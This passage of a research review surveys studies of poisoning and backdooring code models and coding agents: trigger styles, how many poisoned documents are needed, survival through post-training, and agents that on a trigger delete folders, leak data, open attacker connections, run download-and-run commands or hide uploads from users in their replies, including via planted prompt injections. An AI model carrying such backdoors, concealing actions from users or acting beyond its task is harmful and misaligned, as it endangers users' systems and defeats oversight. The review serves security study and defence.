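| Too few hashing iterations | 1% → 1% | 1% → 1% | 1% → 0% |
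| Cross-site scripting (attackers can run scripts in a visitor's browser) | 1% → 1% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 0% |

These results are much less consistent than the 2020 results would suggest. The path traversal attack worked well at every model size, two attacks never worked, and the ECB attack worked on the smaller models but failed completely on the largest. Because the path traversal attack was no less effective on larger models, the ECB failure does not show that larger models generally resist poisoning. Rubel and colleagues also designed all their poison around the internal representations of the smallest model, so failures on the larger models may have had little to do with their size. They suggest that success depends on how common the relevant library is in the training data and on what kind of change the attacker wants, but they left a proper test of this to others.

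An experiment with less poison shows why studies also need to test prompts without the trigger. In the simpler version of the path traversal attack, at a poison rate of 0.2%, 35% of prompts with the trigger produced at least one insecure suggestion in ten tries. So did 36% of prompts without the trigger, compared with 18% for a model fine-tuned on clean data. The poison had made insecure suggestions more common, but had not taught the model to limit them to prompts with the trigger. At a poison rate of 1%, the figures were 83% with the trigger and 17% without it.

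The researchers made the attack easier by placing the licence notice within 150 lines of the spot where they wanted the flaw. Such notices normally sit at the top of a file, but the models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. Current models can process far more text, so that limit no longer applies, but the tests don't show whether a notice thousands of lines away would still trigger the flaw.

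### A coding style as the trigger

*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a model-poisoning study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, uses the largest models in this line of work. Its trigger is the layout of the developer's own code. Many programmers run a formatter, a tool that adjusts spacing and line breaks to a standard style. The researchers took the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub, excluded those without code or outside contributors, and found that 68% of the rest enforce a style on contributions. An attacker who picks one of these styles can count on some victims to unknowingly supply the trigger with every request.

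The attacker here fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it as a secure coding assistant. About half the examples in the poisoned dataset teach the insecure behaviour, a proportion nobody could reach by planting files on GitHub. The results therefore show what a dishonest publisher could do, but they are weak evidence about the effects of poisoned public data.

Tran and colleagues made a separate backdoored version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 32 billion weights, for each of five weaknesses. They took one suggestion per prompt and checked it with CodeQL, a tool that looks for vulnerabilities in code without running it. The most useful of their three test sets consists of real scripts in which the weakness could plausibly occur:

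| Weakness | Clean model, trigger style | Backdoored model, trigger style | Backdoored model, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input checks | 3.4% | 90.9% | 5.8% |
| Path traversal | 3.5% | 64.8% | 5.4% |
| Command injection (user input reaches the operating system as a command) | 0.0% | 80.9% | 3.6% |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.3% | 95.2% | 9.5% |
| SQL injection (user input reaches a database as a command) | 4.2% | 35.3% | 1.1% |

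A plain-language summary published with *Poison with Style* gives the success rate as 95%, but that figure is for missing input checks on scripts that a language model had generated in the same way as the training data. On 1,000 random real scripts, the rate was 46.8% for the same weakness and 1.0% for SQL injection. Lower rates are expected there because many scripts have no natural place for the flaw. Oddly, cross-site scripting appeared in 83.2% of the random scripts, though the clean model produced none. The backdoored model may have been adding web code that the task didn't call for, which a developer would probably notice.

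The researchers compared the formatting style with a fixed phrase as the trigger. On the real scripts, the style did far better for SQL injection (35.3% against 2.3%), but the two performed about equally for missing input checks and cross-site scripting. The style's main advantage is that the attacker doesn't have to get a phrase into the victim's code. However, the "no trigger" prompts in these tests contained unformatted code, and telling formatted from unformatted code is easier than telling one popular formatter from another.

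The backdoored models were also worse at writing code. The original model solved 85.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, on the first try, while the five backdoored versions solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. On a second test, the score fell from 90.5% to between 80.7% and 84.4%. The abstract mentions a drop of less than 5%, but the scores of the model it describes fell by 5.4 and 6.9 percentage points. A buyer who compared a backdoored model with the original would see the drop, although the attacker could explain it as a side effect of extra security training.

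The method also worked on other models. The average gap between triggered and untriggered prompts was about 60 percentage points for Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, and 62 for a DeepSeek model with 14 billion. Tran and colleagues trained only an adapter, so the attack did not require retraining a whole model. On an older 7-billion-weight model, the smallest adapter they tried produced path traversal flaws in 53.5% of triggered cases, and one with eight times the capacity did so in 64.3%.

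Some attacks that researchers call backdoors in code models don't involve training. In *AKRASIA*, by Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026), the attacker tampers with the prompt and has no access to the weights or the training data. They report average success rates of up to 99.34% against reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

### What an attacker gains when models make mistakes anyway

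Code models write insecure code even when nobody attacks them, so the effect of poisoning has to be compared with a baseline, which varies with the prompt. Tran and colleagues tested the unaltered Qwen model on generated scripts without the trigger style. CodeQL found the tested weakness in 1.6% to 29.3% of the model's suggestions, with an average of 17.8% across the five weaknesses. That is close to the 19% that CrowdStrike measured for DeepSeek-R1 on ordinary prompts. On real scripts, Qwen's average was only 2.6%. Those scripts had all passed a CodeQL check beforehand, and a model may write more secure code when the code it is continuing is secure. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026.

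Even a clean model's low rate of insecure suggestions can leave a project vulnerable. Suppose a project accepts 20 suggestions for functions that handle user input, and each has an independent 3.4% chance of lacking the necessary checks, as with the clean Qwen model. The chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so an attacker who needs only one flaw anywhere in the project has about even odds without a backdoor. With the backdoored model and the trigger style, about 18 of the 20 would be flawed.

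A backdoor gives an attacker control that a clean model doesn't. An attacker who relies on ordinary mistakes has to search many programs for a flaw that may not exist. With a backdoor, the attacker knows in advance what kind of flaw to look for and in what kind of function, and can write the exploit before the victim has written the program. The attacker can also choose the victims, though how precisely depends on the trigger. Schuster and colleagues' features could single out one repository, while a popular coding style selects many unrelated people, most of whom the attacker has no interest in.

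Ordinary mistakes also make it harder to notice when a backdoor activates without its trigger. Tran and colleagues' model for cross-site scripting had a false-trigger rate of 9.5% on real scripts, compared with 1.2% for the clean model, but clean models do as badly on some other tasks. A backdoor that works as intended is harder to hide, because a team that finds the same vulnerability in 18 out of 20 functions will suspect its tools.

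The main studies measure the increase over the baseline. Schuster and colleagues compared each model before and after the attack on the same files, and Tran and colleagues also ran the original model on the triggered prompts. On the real scripts, the backdoor added between 31 and 95 percentage points. The Karlsruhe group's comparison with and without the trigger is a little weaker, because poison can raise both rates, as it did in their 0.2% experiment. Their clean model of 350 million weights is still a useful check on other results. It gave at least one insecure suggestion within ten tries, without a trigger, on 18% of prompts for path traversal, 17% for SQL injection and 3% for weak hashing. Aghakhani and colleagues used different prompts, so these rates can't simply be subtracted from their 20.42%, but a good part of that figure might have appeared without an attack.

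These comparisons all count suggestions, but a flawed suggestion can lead to a break-in only if someone accepts it. Aghakhani and colleagues cite a study by Perry and others in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote more vulnerabilities than those without one, so programmers may often accept flawed suggestions. Rubel and colleagues note that many of the weaknesses are also harmless unless an outsider can control the data that reaches them. In *Poison with Style*, CodeQL both selected the vulnerable training examples and scored the results, so every success in that study is a flaw that CodeQL can detect. A team already running CodeQL on new code would have received a warning each time.

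## Does a backdoor planted in pretraining last, and how much data does it take?

A backdoor planted in pretraining can survive the training that turns a model into an agent and still make that agent issue a harmful command. In the experiment that showed this, the attack worked reliably on the largest model with about 500,000 poisoned documents, but hardly at all with a few thousand. Another experiment needed only 250 documents, but its backdoor made the model produce gibberish.

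### 250 documents were enough to produce gibberish

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's text at random positions. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice the standard amount of text, and ran every setup three times.

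The poisoned documents taught the models to write random tokens after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probabilities to the tokens in a text. If every token had a probability of 1%, for example, the perplexity would be 100. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed at every size.

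The study had no runs between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so the minimum could lie anywhere in that range. In charts that Anthropic published with the study, the two largest models start to respond after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which suggests that their minimum is near the lower end. The charts also show that the effect of 250 documents varied by model, with a final perplexity increase of about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 520 for the other three.

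As a share of the largest model's training data, this is a tiny amount of poison:

- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens on average = 420,000 tokens;
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of its data. They were enough in both cases, even though their share of the data differed by a factor of more than 20. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. If the number of documents matters instead, a larger corpus gives the attacker more places to plant documents and doesn't require more of them.

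It is unclear why so much extra clean text makes so little difference. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. Ordinary text also rarely contains the trigger, so training on it presumably does little to contradict the planted rule. The second explanation fits the runs in which the researchers halved or doubled the clean text but kept the model the same size, because 250 poisoned documents were still enough to plant the backdoor.

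Anthropic says it chose gibberish partly because it can measure the effect directly on a pretrained model. A backdoor that produces vulnerable code is hard to measure until further training has taught the model to write code on request. Gibberish is also easy to learn because any nonsense will do, whereas a harmful command has to be correct. Anthropic leaves open whether the result would hold for backdoored code, which earlier work had found harder to achieve.

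### Clean data does not always dilute the poison

Souly and colleagues found much the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples in total, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned ones to push the attack success rate above 80%. For n examples in total, of which β were poisoned, they fitted this formula:

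success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Setting the success rate to 80% and solving for β gives about 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 37 when n is 100,000. By this formula, a hundredfold increase in data requires only five more poisoned examples. Both results are well below the 50 to 90 that the experiments needed, so the formula is more reliable for showing how little the total amount of data matters than for predicting how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

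Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In an experiment from *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model told to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that included a particular first name. The lists contained no German. When the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the newly trained model answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt included the name, and never otherwise.

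They explain this with a simple regression model. Let a be the part of the German habit that the language model attaches to the task of writing number lists, and b the part it attaches to the name. In the poisoned examples the task and the name always occur together, so the data determine only the sum a + b. Training then tends to attach the habit to the task, so the habit doesn't appear in ordinary conversations, which don't involve number lists. The clean lists involve the same task without the name or the German habit, so they push a towards zero and leave b to account for the difference between the poisoned and clean examples.

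The attacker still needs enough poisoned examples. In another of these experiments, archaic bird names led a model to answer as if it were living in the 19th century. When trained on 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, the model did so in 77.3% of its answers to prompts with the trigger, compared with 7.7% when only 100 examples in a dataset of the same size were poisoned. These were fine-tuning experiments with payloads other than code, and the clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones, so it's unclear how far the effect would carry over to a web corpus. But they show that a developer can't judge a suspicious dataset by training on it alone.

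The percentage of poisoned data is more useful for predicting general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that a model's loss of quality on clean text grows with this percentage, roughly as a power law.

### What later training does to a planted behaviour

A pretraining backdoor has to survive the clean text that follows the poison, and then post-training. Souly and colleagues tested the effect of clean text by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and teaching it to switch to German after a trigger. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had spread the poison through the data. In a related test, five fully poisoned batches near the end of a 143,000-batch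 run produced a backdoor that still partly worked after about 1,000 clean batches.

Training aimed at the payload removed it much faster. The researchers fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. Just 100 such examples brought the rate below 30% for the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo. This test favored the defender because the examples countered the switch into German. A developer who didn't know the payload would get the same result only if ordinary safety training happened to cover it.

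This study's own tests suggest that pretraining backdoors do not survive post-training, although Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that they do. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence of survival in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and then turned them into chatbots. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the chatbots produced gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. The backdoor still clearly worked with 0.001% poisoned, or 1 million tokens, which is a little over twice the 420,000 in the 250-document experiments.

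A backdoor that made the model repeat its private instructions also survived post-training. One meant to make it obey harmful requests did not, even at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Post-training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests, which directly counter that backdoor, but nothing that trains a model not to write gibberish after a particular phrase. That would explain the difference, but the models' limited ability might too. The trigger still changed their answers to harmful requests, often into incoherent text, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a more capable model might have learned the full behaviour.

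A command that downloads and runs a stranger's script is more like the gibberish than the refusals in this respect, because standard safety examples are mostly conversations and rarely cover what an agent should type into a terminal.

### A harmful command that survived post-training

Hu and colleagues ran the most complete test so far. They trained models of the Qwen3 design from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text in which 0.1% of the tokens were poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, which answers requests with commands for the user's terminal. They first trained each model on about 144,000 example answers, of which half were general, most of the rest were about using a terminal, and some were about safety. They then trained it on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers on safety, and finally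 used reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks that a program could grade.

The payload was the download-and-run command described earlier. The researchers compared two triggers. One was a type of file path, containing a certain company's name, that could occur naturally in a user's request. The other was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The table shows the success rates after all post-training, as the average of three training runs with the lowest and highest run in brackets:

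| Trigger | Model size (weights) | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| Ordinary file path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| Ordinary file path | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |
| Rare characters | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2%) |
| Rare characters | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1%) |
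| Rare characters | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |

With the file path, the largest model produced the harmful command about half the time, so it was dangerous even to someone who asked only once. The rare characters worked on fewer than one attempt in 50. Results also varied widely between runs. For the middle-sized model with the file path, one run ended at 24.4% and another at 83.5%, although only the random settings had changed. A single run of this kind is therefore weak evidence.

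Post-training did not weaken the attack on the largest model. With the file path, Pass@32 averaged 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after training on example answers, 91.3% after the safety pairs and 92.7% at the end. The score after pretraining is low because the model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. One of the three runs scored only 1.3% at that point, but all three finished above 87%. A developer who tested for the backdoor right after pretraining could easily have missed it.

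The poison caused the behaviour, because models trained on clean data never produced the command in any test. The poisoned agents never produced it on 300 ordinary terminal requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on versions of the rare-character prompts without the trigger. The path trigger worked equally well on file paths that appeared in the poisoned documents and on those that did not.

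The poisoned models did not perform noticeably worse than the clean model. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After all post-training, they chose the right program to run on 67.2% of terminal requests and matched the whole reference command on 11.5%, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean model. The backdoored agents in *Kerkoporta* lost some coding ability, but someone relying on these benchmark scores would have had no reason to suspect Hu and colleagues' models.

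The difference between the two triggers may be due as much to the test requests as to the triggers themselves. The requests with the file path were for setting up software, where downloading and running a script is normal. For the rare characters, the researchers left out download and installation requests because those might have set off the payload by themselves. The command therefore suited the file-path requests much better. The controls also don't include setup requests with an unrelated file path. Accidental firing seems most likely on those requests, so the zero on ordinary terminal requests may make the backdoor look more selective than it is.

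These agents were also much simpler than a commercial coding agent. They answered one request at a time, and the researchers checked the text of each answer for the harmful command but did not run it. The study shows that the association between trigger and command can survive post-training, but the researchers did not test whether it would survive a long session in which the agent reads files, sees errors and changes its plan.

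### Why 250 documents did not plant the command

The poison rate of 0.1% sounds small, but it amounted to about 500,000 documents. By the estimate Graf and colleagues made for web comments, an attacker would have to try about 385 million pages to get that many into a corpus, against 190,000 pages for 250 documents. Hu and colleagues therefore also tried smaller amounts. The table gives the final Pass@32 results, with a dash where there was no run:

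| Poisoned documents | Rare characters, 0.6 billion | Rare characters, 1.7 billion | Rare characters, 4 billion | File path, 0.6 billion | File path, 1.7 billion | File path, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% | – | – | – |
| About 500,000 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |

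The bottom row repeats the three-run averages. Every other figure comes from a single run, and in those runs the two smaller models were trained on smaller corpora of 15 and 40 billion tokens.

According to the paper's abstract, the attack still worked at a poison rate of 0.0005%. That was the rate in the 2,500-document run on the largest model, where 1.4% of prompts with the trigger produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. The command appeared in 0.07% of all attempts, or about one in 1,400. The same prompts without the trigger never produced it, so the backdoor was probably real, but it worked too rarely for an attacker to rely on.

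With 50,000 documents, the attack on the same model succeeded slightly less often, at 0.8% rather than 1.4%. On 1,000 prompts, that is 8 successes rather than 14, a difference that chance could easily produce even without variation between training runs. Hu and colleagues attribute the reversal to noise. They compare both results with a run at 0.1% that reached 20.0%, but that was the best of the three runs at that rate, so the attack may weaken less steeply than the comparison suggests.

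The middle-sized model reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents, but none of its three runs with ten times as many got above 9.4%. The poison rate was also lower with 50,000 documents, at 0.025% against 0.1%, so neither the count nor the percentage can explain the result. Either luck plays a very large part, or corpus size matters in a way nobody has worked out. The way the documents present the association also matters. The largest model, poisoned at the same 0.1% rate with another style of document, reached a Pass@32 of only 3.2% with the file path.

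The command never appeared in the five runs that used 250 documents. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, who showed that the number of documents needed for one simple payload barely changes as the model and its corpus grow. Their result doesn't establish that other payloads need the same number, and they leave more complex behaviour, including harmful actions by agents, for later work. They also measured the gibberish straight after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues measured the command after several more stages of clean training.

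Comparing the studies by number of documents is also slightly unfair, because the documents differed in length. If 50,000 of Hu and colleagues' documents make up 0.01% of 100 billion tokens, each has about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish study. At that length, 2,500 of their documents contain about 500,000 tokens, so they are the better match for the 420,000 tokens that were enough for gibberish. None of the four runs with 2,500 documents went above 1.4%.

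For the file path, the much more successful trigger, the largest model was tested only with 250 documents and with about 500,000. The number needed for a dependable attack could therefore lie anywhere in that 2,000-fold range. One person could plausibly write 250 documents and get them online, while 500,000 would take a large automated operation.

### Do larger models learn poison more easily?

Hu and colleagues found higher average success in larger models for both triggers. All three sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same share of poison, so the comparison is reasonably well controlled, although the results of individual runs overlap. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through post-training.

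Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested a much wider range of model sizes in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, but by fine-tuning existing models. They used 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and trained each on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. One of the three kinds of poison was a backdoor that made the models write safe web code when the prompt gave one year and code with a cross-site scripting flaw when it gave another.

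Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, but the evidence for this is weakest for the code backdoor. After five passes through the data, the trend with model size had a p-value of 0.001 for obeying harmful requests, 0.022 for political bias and 0.129 for the code backdoor. A p-value of 0.129 means that a trend at least this strong would appear about 13% of the time if size made no difference. The code backdoor trend became statistically significant when the researchers excluded Google's Gemma 2 models, but this is weak confirmation because they had already seen that those models didn't fit the trend.

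Larger Gemma 2 models seemed to learn the other two kinds of poison less readily than small ones. For the code backdoor, Bowen and colleagues put the probability of the same pattern at only 64%. They suggest that the pattern might arise because Google trains smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, or because the smallest Gemma 2 was unusually easy to poison. They also tried the code backdoor on four OpenAI models of the time. Most did not learn it, though GPT-4o mini learned it moderately when 2% of the data was poisoned.

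Other pretraining studies don't show a consistent effect of size. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked their private instructions more readily, but saw no clear pattern for their other attacks. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model kept more of a planted preference through later training than the two largest did, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found for their command. These results don't support a general claim that larger models are easier to poison. Fair evidence suggests that, at a fixed poison rate, the fixed command took hold better as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion weights. Good evidence shows that larger size didn't protect models of up to 13 billion weights from the gibberish attack.

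### What remains untested

The most capable models are far larger than any in these pretraining experiments and train on far more text. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great for those models, because attack success was still rising at the largest size they tested, but they describe this as unconfirmed. The amount of data an attacker would need depends heavily on whether this kind of payload requires a certain number of poisoned documents or a certain percentage of the training data. In a hypothetical corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 500,000 poisoned documents of 200 tokens each would make up 0.001%. Reaching 0.1% would take 50 million such documents.

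Commercial training also includes stages that these experiments left out or kept small. Many developers now add a phase between pretraining and post-training, called midtraining, which uses a higher proportion of carefully selected text. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows whether poison would survive this in the same way. Their reinforcement learning used just 200 tasks, and longer training on realistic work might have changed the agent's behaviour much more. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gives some reason to expect mixed results. In its experiments on open-weight agents, further fine-tuning could erase, weaken or preserve the link between trigger and action. Sometimes the agent still recognised the trigger but took a different action.

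The biggest gap is that none of these pretraining experiments included malicious code fitted to each program. Post-training might weaken a model's ability to hide a working flaw in unfamiliar software more easily than it weakens a memorised command. It might also help the attacker, since it makes the model better at programming. The code backdoor that Bowen and colleagues tested is closer to this kind of payload, but they planted it by fine-tuning and at poison rates of at least 0.5%, which is 10,000 times the lowest rate that Hu and colleagues tried.

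## How reliably does a backdoored coding agent act on its trigger?

In the most detailed tests so far, backdoored coding agents carried out the planted command in 86% to 100% of trials on tasks like those in their training data. On unfamiliar software projects, the success rate ranged from zero to about 95%, depending mainly on how much poisoned training data the attacker had used. The rate usually fell when the same model ran in a different harness.

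A backdoor can fail at more points in a coding agent than in a chatbot. With a chatbot, the trigger is usually in the user's message, and the attack succeeds if the payload appears in the reply. A coding agent's trigger is often in a project file, so the agent has to come across it while working, perhaps after many other steps. The model then has to react to it among thousands of words of other text and write the harmful command in the exact form the harness accepts. Finally, the harness has to run the command, and the command has to work on that machine.

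In one set of trials in *Kerkoporta*, some runs failed at each step of the attack. Syros and colleagues gave their smaller model a routine request about dotenv, a popular code library, and put the trigger in a file name. In 20 runs, the agent encountered the file name in 15, issued the planted command in 7, and issued a working version of it in only 2. The paper reports a success rate of 13.3% (2 of 15) because it excludes runs in which the agent never encountered the trigger. Across all 20 runs, the rate is 10%.

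### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar projects

The two models in *Kerkoporta* are versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion weights, small enough to run on ordinary hardware. In the five unfamiliar open-source projects, the researchers gave the agent everyday requests, such as summarising the project or listing its test files. They ran each request 20 times with the trigger and 20 times without it. The table gives attack success rates in Claude Code:

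| Payload | Model size (weights) | Familiar tasks, 25% poison | Unfamiliar projects, 25% poison | Familiar tasks, 50% poison | Unfamiliar projects, 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the working folder | 4 billion | 95.3% | 63.4% | 95.3% | 84.4% |
| Delete the working folder | 9 billion | 100% | 49.2% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Leak the user's commands | 4 billion | 92.2% | 32.7% | 85.9% | 94.8% |
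| Leak the user's commands | 9 billion | 95.3% | 58.4% | 93.8% | 84.1% |
| Let the attacker connect | 4 billion | 85.9% | 44.3% | 93.7% | 89.7% |
| Let the attacker connect | 9 billion | 96.9% | 57.9% | 95.3% | 89.0% |

With about 2,400 clean examples, these rates mean roughly 600 and 1,200 poisoned ones, or about 17% and 25% of the final training mix.

Doubling the amount of poisoned data made little difference on familiar tasks, but it raised the success rate on unfamiliar projects by between 21 and 62 percentage points. The command-leaking payload, tested at poisoning rates of 10% and below, sometimes worked on familiar tasks but never on unfamiliar projects. The larger model was no more consistent than the smaller one.

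The results also varied widely between projects, which the averages don't show. At the 25% rate, the smaller model carried out each payload in 90% to 95% of runs on one project and never on another. The projects differ in the request, the files and the place where the trigger appears, so it's hard to tell what caused the gap. At the 50% rate, 16 of the 30 combinations of model, payload and project reached 100%, and the lowest was 36.8%.

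To measure what the model has learned, it makes sense to exclude runs in which the trigger never appeared, but an attacker would care about those runs too. The best average in the table, 94.8%, corresponds to 85 successes in 100 runs when they are included.

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model, payload and poison rate, the agent never produced the payload without the trigger. The other combination averaged the 5% mentioned earlier. Each zero rate comes from only 100 runs of five requests, so the true rate could be as high as 3%.

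Other studies of agents report even higher success, but on tasks that resemble the training data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion weights to upload the user's login credentials once the date reached a certain year. On 1,000 held-out requests with the trigger, every version of the models issued the command at least 99.6% of the time. On the same requests with an earlier date, the rate was at most 0.6%. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports rates of about 100% with the trigger and about 0% without it, for backdoors that paired several types of trigger with seven harmful actions, such as deleting a file or transferring money. Neither study tested whether the backdoor carried over to a different kind of work, so their results should be compared with the "familiar tasks" columns in the table.

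### What happens in a different harness

Each harness defines its tools in its own way, and an attacker who publishes a model can't choose which one a victim will use. Syros and colleagues prepared their poisoned examples for Claude Code, then ran the finished models in two other harnesses without adapting them. Pi is open source, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. The table gives average success over the five unfamiliar projects at the 50% poison rate:

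| Model size (weights) | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 97.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% |
| 9 billion | 91.0% | 77.0% | 63.0% |

The Claude Code figures differ from those in the earlier table, apparently because they come from separate runs.

Claude Code and Pi both have a tool that takes a shell command directly, whereas Codex expects the command in a different form. Syros and colleagues think this difference probably explains the larger drop in Codex. When the agents issued the planted command, they almost always reproduced it correctly, so when the backdoor failed, it was usually because they carried on with the user's task as if the trigger weren't there. The averages again hide some extreme cases. On one project, the smaller model went from 100% in Claude Code to zero in both other harnesses.

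An attacker can also limit a backdoor to one harness on purpose. In a separate experiment, the researchers made the backdoor depend on a tool that only Claude Code offers. With that tool available, the success rate was 62.8% for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger. It fell to zero for both models when the researchers removed the tool or switched to Pi. A company that tests a model in one harness and deploys it in another could therefore miss a backdoor that works nearly every time in the deployed agent.

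### What a user might notice

Syros and colleagues used a short period of reinforcement learning on clean tasks to repair the damage that the backdoor had done to ordinary work. Here are the average scores on two benchmarks, one of tasks in a terminal and one of repairs to real software:

| Model size and benchmark | Original model | With the backdoor | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, terminal tasks | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
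| 4 billion, software repair | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 9 billion, terminal tasks | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9 billion, software repair | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

According to the abstract, the backdoored models can outperform the clean ones, but these scores show this only for the smaller model on terminal tasks. The larger model recovered almost nothing on terminal tasks and nothing on software repair, where it finished seven points below the original. It does much better when runs that hit the time limit are excluded, scoring 57.9% on software repair against 59.2% for the original, but those runs still leave the user with a broken program.

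A drop like this doesn't necessarily indicate an attack, since Syros and colleagues cite other work in which fine-tuning on clean data lowered small coding models' scores by about five points.

The models' written reasoning contained a much clearer sign. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored models wrote that they had noticed it and were going to issue the payload. A person or program reading this text could have caught the attack if it could stop the harness before the command ran. These statements also helped the attack work. In versions of the models without them, the success rate on unfamiliar projects was 1.0% for the smaller model and zero for the larger.

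This sign may not last, because the larger model succeeded on 60.9% of familiar tasks even without the statements. Syros and colleagues also cite a study in which a poisoned model produced the attacker's chosen output while its reasoning looked harmless.

The agent's final reply to the user is much less useful for detecting the upload. In the main tests in *SilentCall*, no reply mentioned it. The poisoned training caused this omission, because the original model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies when given the same command and its result. At least 95% of the uploads also came alongside the command that the user's task required, so the work continued as expected and a user who read only the reply would have no reason to worry.

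These studies provide little evidence about agents that ask for permission before acting. Syros and colleagues excluded cases where a person intervenes during the task, so their rates describe agents working unattended. An approval step would let users block any command they recognised as harmful.

### Agents for customer service and web browsing

A year before *Kerkoporta*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested backdoors in two other kinds of agent. One handles customer requests in τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to look up and change orders or bookings. The other carries out tasks on websites in WebArena. In both, the main payload was an extra tool call that sent private information to an outside server. The researchers compared three ways for the attacker to get in:

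- **Poisoned fine-tuning data.** With 100 poisoned examples, the customer-service agent leaked data in 97.1% of tasks. With 454, the web agent did so in 99.1%.
- **A backdoored base model.** The developer starts from a model that already has a backdoor and fine-tunes it on clean data. The leak rate stayed above 90% for customer service and at 100% for web browsing.
- **A poisoned environment.** The developer has a stronger agent perform tasks and uses recordings of its work to train a cheaper one. The attacker plants instructions in a web page or tool result that the stronger agent will read. If it obeys, the harmful action becomes part of the training data. The rates were 100% for customer service, with 200 poisoned examples, and 91.7% for web browsing, with 1,242.

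A poisoned environment requires the least access, since the attacker never touches the dataset or the model. The attack is also partly a prompt injection, because the trigger in the final test was the same instruction text that had fooled the stronger agent. Even before the poisoned training, the cheaper agents obeyed it in 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks. The training made them far more vulnerable, but it accounts for only part of the final 100% and 91.7% rates.

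Boisvert and colleagues found much the same problem with unfamiliar work as Syros and colleagues did. They poisoned agents on tasks from a shop and then tested them on tasks from an airline. The poison rates in this table are relative to the clean examples:

| Poison rate | 3 billion weights: shop | 3 billion weights: airline | 7 billion weights: shop | 7 billion weights: airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
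| 5% | 47.0% | 1.0% | 99.7% | 82.1% |
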